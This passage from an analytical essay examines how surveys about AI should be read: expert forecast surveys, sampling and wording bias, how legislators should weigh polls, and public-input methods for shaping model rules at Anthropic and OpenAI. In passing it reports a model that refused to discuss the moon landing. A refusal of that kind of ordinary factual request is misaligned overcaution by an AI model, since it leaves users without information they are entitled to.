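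Grace also doubts that researchers who write "5 percent" mean something like one in a million, because they could have rounded such a small chance to 0 or 1 percent. That sounds reasonable, but the college graduates also gave a median of 5 percent for extinction from all causes, and their estimates fell sharply when they saw examples of rare events. Researchers may be better with numbers, which AI Impacts could test by showing a random group of them the same examples.

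### What has happened since 2023

The 2023 forecasts are now mainly a record of what researchers believed less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence had already moved 13 years closer in the 14 months between the two surveys. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, but in October 2025 its FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon".

Respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled one of those, the Riemann hypothesis. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The earlier annual record was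 four. The survey's milestone required AI to work without further human input, so these results may not match it exactly, but AI's mathematical ability has grown much faster than respondents expected.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the general public were further off. For 2025 alone, however, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

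These misses are a reason to distrust the later dates, particularly for work done on a computer. They are weaker evidence about "every occupation", which includes surgeons and electricians. They also cannot show which of the two definitions produced better forecasts, because neither milestone has been reached.

Researchers' policy views may have changed too. In 2023, 35 percent said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27 percent chose the current speed and 38 percent chose faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Some of that increase is probably real, but the 2023 question asked about optimism and did not offer stopping as an option.

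### Is a 23 percent vote a 23 percent chance?

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, originally said that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28 percent chance of slow progress, but the panelists had not given those probabilities.

The questionnaire in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists" would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The institute asked for a vote share because it can check the answer in 2030 and reward accurate forecasters.

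Critics on an online forum pointed out that a predicted vote share is not a probability. Suppose one panelist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23 percent of her colleagues to call it rapid anyway. Another sees a 23 percent chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and a 77 percent chance that nobody will. Both could answer 23 percent, although the first sees no chance of rapid progress. Similarly, a candidate who is expected to get 55 percent of the vote doesn't necessarily have a 55 percent chance of winning.

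One of the report's authors, speaking unofficially, at first defended the probabilities. He argued that the question relied on the panel's collective judgment to decide the outcome, and offered to add the words "best matching". The institute later changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The critics were right, and adding "best matching" alone would not have fixed the problem.

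Their other complaint was that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, which left no suitable option for someone who expected AI to stall. In that scenario, by 2030 AI could do about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots would load dishwashers in some homes. The author replied that someone who expected a stall could still choose "slow" as the closest match, that the question wasn't meant to cover extremes, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

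That reply is adequate for the vote itself, but it means that panelists who voted for "slow" were not necessarily predicting everything in the description. The three scenarios may also have made fast progress seem normal. The institute could have tested this by showing some panelists a fourth scenario with almost no progress. The complaint looks weaker now than it did in 2025, at least outside robotics, because AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways in the slow scenario, and it has already done better than that in mathematics.

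By spring 2026 the institute was asking a clearer question. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80 percent and, if it happened, expected it in 2050.

That date is three years later than AI Impacts' 2047, even though LEAP's definition is easier to meet. The definition covers only non-physical work and lets the AI cost up to five times as much as a human. LEAP's experts were also a different group and had to predict what a panel would agree on, so the two dates don't show that experts have become more cautious. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's experts in fact raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040.

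### Who counts as an expert

AI Impacts surveyed people who publish AI research, while LEAP defines expertise more broadly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks. The experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* were foreign policy specialists. They may know a lot about how governments will respond to AI, but readers of the headline might expect computer scientists.

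The choice of experts can affect a survey's results more than the wording. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent among superforecasters, 3 percent among AI experts and 4.75 percent among specialists in existential risk generally. People who think the risk is high are more likely to make a career of studying it, so the specialists' higher estimates may partly reflect views they held before entering the field rather than what they learned in it.

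The people who answer a survey may also differ from those who ignore it. If concerned researchers are r times as likely to reply as others, and a share p of respondents are concerned, the true share is

p / (p + r(1 − p))

In a discussion of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered what would happen if concerned people were three times as likely to reply as others. If 40 percent of respondents were concerned, the true share would then be about 18 percent. A much smaller bias could change the headline median. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, at least a 5 percent chance. If they were 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be just under half, and the median would fall below 5 percent.

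AI Impacts has good evidence against a large bias. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, and people who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment. But response rates differed between groups. For example, people working in industry were only 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, although their median estimate of the risk matched that of academics. A fairly large bias might change the exact median, but it would still be true that many AI researchers take catastrophic risk seriously.

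### Funders and the questions they pay for

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on reducing AI risk, paid for the AI Impacts survey. Grace says she has little reason to please funders because money for such surveys is easy to find, and that much of this survey's funding went to respondents to reduce bias. AI Impacts also published its questions and anonymised data, which makes deliberate slanting easier to detect.

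A funder can influence a survey without asking for a particular result, by supporting researchers who already find its concerns important. One part of the questionnaire looks tilted. It presented the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that highly capable AI could pursue badly specified goals, with no counterargument, and asked whether the argument pointed to an important problem. Respondents had two "no" options and three "yes" options, and 86 percent chose a "yes".

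Respondents then rated how valuable it was to work on the problem today compared with other problems in AI. Of these, 31 percent called it more valuable, 30 percent less valuable, and 39 percent saw no difference. A campaigner could quote the 86 percent and a sceptic the 31 percent, but the second question is more useful for deciding how to spend research money.

Other wording in the survey seems harmless. Adding fair treatment and bias to the examples of AI safety research shown to half the respondents made no significant difference to how highly they thought society should prioritise such research.

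### Experts and the public on jobs

In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 73 percent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23 percent of the American public. The figures come from 2024 surveys by Pew Research Center, which asked both groups the same question.

That question is about how people work, but readers can easily mistake it for one about whether people will have work. When Pew asked about the number of jobs, 64 percent of the public expected fewer, as did 39 percent of the experts, whose answers to the other question sounded optimistic. The gap between the public and the experts was 25 points instead of 50.

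The size of the gap between experts and the public also depends on who represents the public. Pew found that 56 percent of experts and 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. LEAP asked a similar question in spring 2026 and got 57.5 percent from experts and 42 percent from the public, so nearly all the difference between the surveys is in the public's answers. LEAP's public sample consists largely of especially engaged participants from earlier studies, reweighted to match the population. Pew also offered a middle answer, which may have drawn people away from the positive one.

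Experts and the public agree on some subjects. In LEAP's survey, 68 percent of experts and 67 percent of the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

A question about people's own lives can mean different things to different groups, even when the wording is identical. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with staff at Anthropic, where the study was done. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. The staff expect faster progress in general, but many of them also write software, while the American workers include nurses and roofers. The researchers could ask both groups about the same job to separate beliefs about AI from differences between jobs.

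## How policymakers should weigh a poll

In July 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reported that voters in political battlegrounds favoured a new federal AI agency and a government-designed test for AI models. It also said the polling suggested lawmakers would face "increasing pressure" to back such laws. The poll is decent evidence of voters' support but not of pressure on lawmakers, because people can favour a law without caring whether their representative votes for it.

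Politicians use polls to argue that a policy is popular, legitimate, or wise, or that voters will reward whoever passes it, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The policy is popular | An accurate description, a realistic alternative and a sample that resembles the public |
| It is legitimate | A lawful process, a hearing for the people affected, and signs that the losing side will accept the result |
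| Voters will reward it | Signs that the issue changes votes, such as its salience (how much it matters to people compared with other issues) and election results |
| It is wise | Evidence on the size of the problem and on what the policy would achieve and cost |

A policy decision can be legitimate without being popular. Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was legitimate because California's constitution gives governors that power, even though most polls found majority support for the bill. Popularity can still make a law work better. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) argue in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* that people are more likely to comply with rules that match their preferences. That is plausible, but their survey measured preferences, not compliance.

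### Worry and the size of a risk

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65 percent of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI and 42 percent expect AI to have a negative effect on the country. A legislator can fairly conclude from these numbers that many people want action, but she can't use them to decide whether the yearly chance of an AI-assisted biological attack is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

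Most respondents know little about the technology. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They asked whether chatbots like ChatGPT work by using prediction techniques, following a fixed set of rules, or copying how the human brain works. In the group that read no political message, only 24 percent chose prediction, less than the one third expected from random guessing, while 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene.

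That combination is reasonable, since people can want drugs tested without knowing any pharmacology. But someone has to work out how dangerous a drug is by means other than a survey of patients.

People's preferences may also depend on facts that nobody knows yet. Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, report an 11-country survey from spring 2024 that described different scenarios for AI's effects at work. Demand for strict rules was highest when jobs disappeared without extra profit for firms, and fell sharply when new jobs appeared alongside the losses. A poll like this can show a legislator what people would want in each scenario, but she still needs labour economists to tell her which is likelier.

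### Following opinion or using judgment

In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a representative owed them his judgment, and betrayed them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. His argument applies well to AI bills. A legislator can read the whole text, ask engineers what an audit would find and bargain over amendments, while most voters see a sentence or two. Voters can remove her from office if the law turns out badly.

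Burke's argument assumes that officials know more than the public. But *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that 52 percent of elected county, city and township officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30 percent felt adequately informed. Most of these officials did not expect to make such decisions soon, and members of Congress have staff to advise them, so the share who feel inadequately informed may be lower among national politicians.

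Officials who ignore polls may also misjudge what their constituents want. In 2014 David Broockman and Christopher Skovron compared the guesses of 3,765 American politicians with their constituents' opinions on nine issues. State legislative politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans overestimated it most. AI was not among the issues, but there is no obvious reason to expect politicians to guess better on a newer subject.

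Hatz and colleagues asked local officials for their own views, not for their estimates of public opinion. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 percent of 524 officials in spring 2022 to 74 percent of 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Among Republican officials, it rose from 43 to 68 percent. Local officials may therefore largely agree with the public on the general question of whether to regulate AI, whether or not they know it.

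Those who think policymakers should follow public opinion also argue that polls can offset lobbying. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency and AI companies spent $250 million on the 2026 midterm elections. People without lobbyists have few ways other than polls to be heard between elections.

They can also point to the public's own view, though it is weak evidence. *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports surveys in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. Respondents estimated that federal officials make the decision most Americans would make only 35 percent of the time, but this figure reflects their impression of Congress rather than a count of its votes. Large majorities also said Congress would serve the common good better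 if the people had more influence, an unsurprising result because hardly anyone would tell a pollster that people like them should have less influence.

Policymakers should give public opinion the most weight on what people value, such as how long they would wait for new medicines in return for fewer accidents, and much less on technical questions, such as whether a particular test would detect a dangerous model. Most AI bills involve both kinds of question. SB 1047's $100 million threshold, for example, was partly a technical guess about which models could be dangerous and partly a choice about which companies should bear the cost.

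### Support after hearing both sides

Giving people the arguments before they decide can make a poll more useful. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 1,202 adults that did this. Experts from each side of the debate reviewed the material for accuracy and balance.

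The Program for Public Consultation's questionnaire *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts with a briefing on AI's benefits and on harms it has caused. It then describes a proposal to test AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, before anyone can use them. Respondents judged five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternating order. They then rated the proposal from 0 to 10 and, finally, chose "favor" or "oppose".

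Each argument for testing convinced between 77 and 84 percent of respondents, and each argument against it convinced between 59 and 69 percent. The first argument in favour convinced 83 percent and the first against convinced 60 percent, so at least 43 percent must have found both convincing, which is the ambivalence Zaller and Feldman described. The most successful opposing argument was that federal bureaucrats could insert their own political bias into the tests.

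In the end, 79 percent of respondents favoured the proposal and 20 percent opposed it. When rating it, 70 percent chose a number above 5, the point labelled "just tolerable", and 15 percent chose exactly 5. So at least 9 percent of respondents favoured the proposal despite having rated it just tolerable or worse.

In February 2026, the same programme asked 2,509 adults about similar proposals in short questions with no list of arguments (Program for Public Consultation, *Common Ground 2026*, 2026).

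| Proposal | In favour after arguments, 2025 (%) | In favour on a short question, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Government test before use | 79 | 78 |
| Government audits of programs in use | 78 | 74 |
| Labels on deepfakes (realistic AI fakes) | 80 | 86 |
| No deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80 | 82 |
| Treaty against fully autonomous weapons | 74 | 79 |

The results are close, which suggests that support for these policies doesn't depend on people having heard only one side. But the two surveys were not a split ballot, because six months of AI news separated them and the wording differed. The 2025 version of the treaty, for example, included an international agency to enforce it. The short question on testing also included an argument in favor, that the tests would protect privacy and prevent bias.

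Another weakness of the 2025 design is its forced-choice format. Considering the details of SB 1047 mainly made AIPI's July respondents less sure, and the Maryland questionnaire could not record such doubts.

### Deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative sample, give its members balanced briefing papers, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A control group answers the surveys without taking part in the discussions, so the organisers can separate the effect of deliberation from that of news between the surveys.

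The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event on Colorado's law about AI systems that make decisions on jobs, housing and health care. It had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Even if these were simple random samples, support among the national participants would have to differ from their control group's by about 9 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and support among the Colorado participants by about 18. Comparing each person's answers before and after the event would be more precise, but 52 people would still give Colorado's legislature only weak evidence of what Coloradans think.

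Policymakers should also consider a poll's sponsors. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* announces the findings of a November 2025 forum on AI agents, held in collaboration with companies including Meta and Microsoft. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, were cautious about using agents for medical and financial tasks, but open to it with safeguards such as user approval. The announcement gives no percentages, though readers can contact the lab for a full briefing. A policymaker should ask for the numbers before citing it, since "open to" could describe 51 percent of participants or 90 percent.

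The usual objection to deliberative events is that participants stop being representative once they learn something, because voters at large will never read the briefing papers. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes this as a trade-off in which small groups gain quality but lose representativeness and reach.

Defenders reply that the aim is to learn what the public would think if it had a good chance to consider the matter. That is reasonable to want to know, especially for a legislator deciding what she could justify to her constituents. But the answer is a poor forecast of how those constituents will vote, because a real campaign gives them attack ads instead of balanced briefings.

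The discussion itself may also push people towards the view their group voices. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that support expressed in discussion strongly predicted how the group's opinion later shifted, and predicted it better when speakers justified their views well. The second finding is encouraging, since good reasons ought to persuade people. But neither finding rules out conformity, and a few articulate participants could strongly influence a group of ten.

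### Choosing between whole proposals

A choice experiment, or conjoint experiment, makes people weigh several features of a policy at once. Lundgren and Tallberg ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and published it in July 2026. Each hypothetical regulation put safety or innovation first, left oversight to government or companies, and was national or international, which made eight possible proposals. Respondents saw the proposals in random pairs, chose one from each pair and rated both.

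Because the features vary at random, the researchers can estimate how much each one affects the choice. Putting safety first instead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points. Government oversight instead of company oversight, and international rules instead of national ones, each raised it by about a quarter as much.

The 12-point gap means that safety-first proposals won about 56 percent of their contests and innovation-first proposals about 44 percent. But in about half of all random pairs, both proposals have the same aim, so the aim can't decide the contest. In the other half, safety-first proposals must have won about 62 percent of the time for their overall figure to be 56 percent.

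Even the 62 percent figure measures the share of choices rather than the share of people. Suppose 40 percent of people always choose international rules. The other 60 percent prefer national rules but care more about other features, so they choose national rules only 60 percent of the time. International rules then account for 64 percent of choices, even though most people prefer national ones.

The pooled results also obscure differences between countries that matter to individual governments. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Because the United States and China are the two leading AI powers, an advocate of a treaty should not cite the seven-country average as though it described opinion in either country. On safety, respondents in every country leaned the same way, though the difference in China could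 have been due to chance.

This design reduces some of the problems of ordinary polls, since nobody can simply agree with every proposal, but it doesn't remove wording effects. "Safety" is an attractive word, and respondents might have chosen differently if the safety-first proposals had included a drawback, such as a two-year delay for new medical software.

### What people say and what they do

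Battiston and colleagues compared respondents' stated intention to sign a petition with whether they signed. They offered respondents an optimistic, a pessimistic and a balanced petition about AI and automation. Almost 43 percent said they intended to sign one. At the end of the survey, respondents could click through to the petition on Change.org, and about 3 percent of the sample signed.

Only about one in 14 of those who said they would sign the petition did. The others may have meant what they said, but signing required them to leave the survey for another website and put their name to a public petition, and the polling company would not let the researchers place the link straight after the question. A petition signed by three percent of a country's adults would still be enormous, but the 43 percent figure overstates how many people would do something about AI.

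The people who signed a petition also differed from those who only said they would. About a quarter of the people in the control group who were willing to sign chose the optimistic petition, but it received only 12 percent of the actual signatures. The balanced petition received 52 percent.

Referendums are a harsher test, because opponents have months to make their case. In September 2012, a poll for the Los Angeles Times and the University of Southern California found that 61 percent of California voters favoured labels on genetically engineered food. Food and chemical companies then spent about $45 million opposing the measure, and it lost with under 49 percent of the vote. In 2016, Maine's voters rejected wider background checks for gun buyers, 52 to 48, although national polls at the time regularly put support above 80 percent. A similar measure passed in Washington State in 2014, but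 with 59 percent of the vote.

If 79 percent of the public supports testing AI, that support can fall further than support of 61 percent would and still be a majority. But a legislator should expect a well-funded campaign against testing to reduce it more than a list of arguments in a survey would.

To predict whether voters will reward a policy, a legislator also needs to know how much they care about it. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81 percent of voters consider it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. But voters can call any number of issues important, and some of these voters may care only about the jobs. When The Argument's poll limited people to two top issues, 6 percent chose AI.

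Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races in the 2026 midterms in which Democrats or their allies ran ads on "tech accountability", compared with two ads mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. The group argues that campaigns test messages before paying to air them, so this many campaigns could hardly be wrong. But the count came out before election day, so it shows only what campaigns expected to work. Most of the ads linked technology companies and data centres to living costs or corruption, and a voter concerned about those issues may have no view on AI audits.

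White found that the side backed by crypto and AI political committees lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. However, Democrats won control of Congress in the same election, so some of the industry's candidates may have lost because of their party. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all issues* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters in the NBC exit polls were most concerned with economic issues.

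A legislator could reasonably conclude that being close to AI companies has become politically risky, but there is much less evidence that voting for safety tests helps legislators win elections.

### Checking a poll in five steps

A legislator's office can check most polls in under an hour if it does the checks in the right order. The poll in the Washington Examiner's article is a good example because its questions are public.

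1. **Read the exact question.** The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battleground?* contains the wording. The question on testing was about programs that make decisions on matters like insurance claims, loans and hiring, and the stated aims were legal compliance, privacy, security and avoiding bias. The Washington Examiner described a test to ensure "that AI models are safe". Someone preparing for a vote on bioweapons tests could easily take the poll as support for those, which it isn't.

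2. **Find the alternative.** Respondents could choose only "favor" or "oppose". They could not say they were unsure, and the question did not mention a cost or a weaker rule. The result therefore says how many prefer government tests to no such tests, not how many would choose them over, say, stronger liability for companies.

3. **Check the sponsor and what it left unpublished.** The university programme says it doesn't advocate policies. But it chose its questions because earlier surveys had found support for the policies in both parties, so the large number of policies with bipartisan support can't show how often Democrats and Republicans agree. It also put 36 questions on other topics before those on AI and initially withheld them, which made it impossible to check whether they had influenced the answers.

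4. **Check the sample.** The article refers to voters, but the programme surveyed 19,564 adults from opt-in panels. Some districts had only about 400 respondents, and the margin of error was as high as 7.6 points. In at least one sample, weighting made one person count almost seven times. None of this threatens a majority of 71 percent, the lowest for testing in any state or district, but it could easily change which district came top.

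5. **Compare across wordings.** The national figure was 78 percent on the short question and 79 percent after ten arguments. AIPI's differently worded question about safety testing before release got 71 percent. Support for testing in some form looks solid.

Policymakers should first check whether a poll asked about the policy they are considering. If it didn't, the remaining checks are irrelevant, because even a perfect sample would only show what people think of a different policy.

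### When to average polls

An office that averages several polls on a bill can get a misleadingly precise figure. For SB 1047, two AIPI polls found net support of +39 and +37, and the Chamber of Commerce's poll found -18. The average is +19, with a margin of error of about 4 points based on the pollsters' reported margins. All three results fall far outside that range.

The average does not measure support for any one bill, because the polls described different bills, and only some described one aimed at small startups. The average also depends on how many polls each sponsor paid for. A second poll like the Chamber's would lower it to +10, and another like AIPI's would raise it to +24, even if Californians' opinions had not changed.

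Averaging polls is sound when they describe the same policy, offer the same alternative and similar answer options, and cover the same population at about the same time. Their results should then differ mostly by chance, which averaging reduces. YouGov's three versions of the question about a six-month pause meet these conditions, and their average of 59 percent is a fair estimate of support across those introductions.

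Policymakers can quickly check two polls by comparing the difference between their results with the margin of error on that difference. For the July and August polls on SB 1047, the difference was nearly six times the margin. When the difference is that large relative to the margin, it is better to report both results with their wording and say which wording describes the bill more accurately.

### What pollsters have to disclose

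None of these checks is possible if the pollster publishes only percentages. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body for American pollsters, has a code of ethics that requires members to disclose the following when they release results:

- who sponsored and conducted the research, and who funded it
- the exact questions and answer options, with any earlier instructions or content that could influence the answers
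- the population the survey is meant to represent
- how the pollster found and recruited respondents, and whether it used a probability sample
- how and in what languages it interviewed people, and on what dates
- the sample size and the precision of the results, including whether the margin of error allows for the design effect
- how it weighted the data and checked their quality
- the limitations of the design

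Under the code, pollsters may report a measure of precision for an opt-in panel only if they explain the statistical model behind it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center puts the survey's dates, sample size, weighting variables and design effect at the start of its AI topline, where readers will see them.

The code binds only the association's members, and it doesn't require them to publish wordings they tested and dropped. A legislator's office can ask the sponsor whether it tested other wordings and, if so, what the results were.

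## Surveys that elicit values for AI alignment

AI developers turn people's answers to some surveys into rules or training data for a model. Asking people for judgments or preferences to decide how an AI system should behave is called value elicitation. It is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to. Developers use these surveys more directly than legislators use polls. A legislator who doubts a poll can read the question, look for other polls and vote as she thinks best.

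Wording matters more in these surveys because a model may apply one answer to millions of conversations that respondents never considered. Even if only 55 percent of people want a chatbot to answer a certain kind of question, a model trained on that result may answer it every time.

Anthropic writes in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that the content of its constitution "directly shapes Claude's behavior". The constitution sets out Anthropic's own vision for its model. In 2023 the company tried out a constitution based on principles from the public.

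### The public constitution of 2023

Anthropic ran the experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that promotes public input into AI. They used Constitutional AI, a method of training a model on written principles. For each prompt in a database, a grader model compares two responses and selects the one that fits a principle better. These selections guide the training.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes a sample of 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. To take part, people had to pick generative AI from a list of topics they had recently discussed with friends or family, and again from a list of news they had read. The team added this screen because people in unscreened pilots submitted off-topic statements. But it also excluded people who had barely heard of AI, even though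 AI may still affect them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center later found that people who don't use AI are much more negative about it, so a sample without the screen might have produced a more cautious constitution.

The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on short statements and add their own. The team supplied 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. The team thought the examples were unlikely to have affected the outcome, because mainly the first few voters saw them. That may be true of the votes, but the examples also showed early participants what a rule should look like, and later participants saw the statements those early participants added. The team could have tested for this influence by giving randomly assigned groups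 different examples and comparing the results.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements, which the Collective Intelligence Project's moderators cut to 275. The moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything they thought a constitution couldn't achieve. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. A different moderator might have kept it as a view about what AI ought to do.

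To choose among the 275, the team used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two opinion groups according to their votes. The score for a statement is

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

This scoring method protects a minority from being outvoted, since strong opposition in either group lowers the score a lot. Suppose 95 percent of group A and 75 percent of group B agree with a statement, and group A is three times as large. Overall support is 90 percent, but the score is 0.71. A statement with 86 percent support in both groups scores 0.74. The team's cut-off was 0.723, so the more popular statement would have failed and the less popular one would have passed.

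The team counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until it had 95 as well, so that training would be more likely to work. This put the cut-off at 0.723, a score with no special significance in the votes. The median score was 0.70, close to the cut-off, and the scores were not very precise. Participants cast 38,252 votes, an average of at most about 139 for each surviving statement. If the groups were equal in size and 85 percent of each agreed, chance would give the score a margin of error of about 0.10, so it probably decided whether some statements near the cut-off became principles.

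The cut-off also removed the most divisive subjects. Participants disagreed over whether AI should put the common good above individual rights, and over whether it should put individual liberty above collective welfare, so the constitution included neither statement. Such conflicts will still come up in a chatbot's conversations, and if the public's principles don't settle them, its responses will depend on the developer's other training choices.

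Huang and colleagues concluded that participants mostly agreed on how chatbots should behave. The format encouraged that agreement, though some of it is surely real. Hardly anyone would vote against "AI should be respectful", and acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, may have raised agreement further. The developers would have learned more from a vote on whether a chatbot should stay respectful when that means softening the truth.

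Finally, the team rewrote the statements as instructions for the grader. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This changes the meaning, because someone can want a respectful chatbot without wanting the most respectful reply available. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the team also merged similar statements, including three about racism, sexism and discrimination that became one long principle nobody had voted on. The team considered quoting each public statement unchanged inside a standard instruction, but decided against it because that would have departed from a style known to work.

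The team then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. Only about half the concepts in the two documents overlapped, but the models scored about the same on tests of language, maths and helpfulness. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It was also more likely to answer some factual questions. For example, it explained why the moon landing was real, while the other model refused to discuss it.

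These are fairly small effects for such a large change in the text, so a single word in one survey question might make no visible difference to a model. But Anthropic admits that using the same prompt database for both models was probably a mistake, since some public principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts. Other training decisions also mattered a great deal. An early version responded to "hey" by apologising for its harmful earlier replies, until the team gave less weight to the harmlessness data.

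### OpenAI and its Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, which the company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a shared framework for "training, evaluation, and governance". In 2025 OpenAI compared it with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of whom lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English, though they could explain their answers in their own language. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) acknowledges that this requirement biased the sample. Translating the prompts would have cost more, but it would have allowed the survey to include people whose views on religion or sex, for example, might differ from those of English readers in the same country.

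OpenAI showed people examples instead of asking them for rules. It selected prompts on which reasonable people might disagree and used AI to write four responses to each. Three were meant to cover a range of realistic opinions, and the fourth came from its GPT-4o model. Participants ranked the four responses, explained their rankings, rated pre-written rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer) and wrote criteria of their own. Having people choose between actual replies avoids the problem of everyone agreeing that AI should be respectful. But researchers can't tell from a ranking alone whether someone disliked all four responses, so they also need to read the explanation.

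The examples left out wider consequences. OpenAI notes, for instance, that people judged erotica without considering children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot. Mentioning either would probably have made some people stricter.

OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec's text. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. If that figure is the share of response pairs that a person and the model put in the same order, two random rankings would agree half the time, so 80 percent is less impressive than it sounds. The model had also been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the responses without the Spec.

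Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, an AI system looked for patterns, drafted new wording and kept the drafts that brought the model's rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the answers and wrote the proposals. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the chatbot to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

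OpenAI's staff then adopted some proposals, deferred some and rejected others. They considered safety policy, product plans and risks that participants couldn't see, such as mass manipulation. This expert review was sensible, but it gave OpenAI even more control than most sponsors have over a poll, because OpenAI both wrote the questions and decided which answers to act on. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

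*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a project that OpenAI released in January 2026, pairs contested prompts with explicit rubrics so that researchers can see why a crowd preferred one response to another. Scores based on these rubrics predicted human rankings that the researchers had not used to build them, and revealed differences in behaviour between models in the GPT-5 family. A rubric is easier to check than a bare ranking because a reader can object to a particular criterion. However, a grader model may interpret words such as "balanced" or "caring" differently from the person who wrote the rubric.

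### Whom should a driverless car spare?

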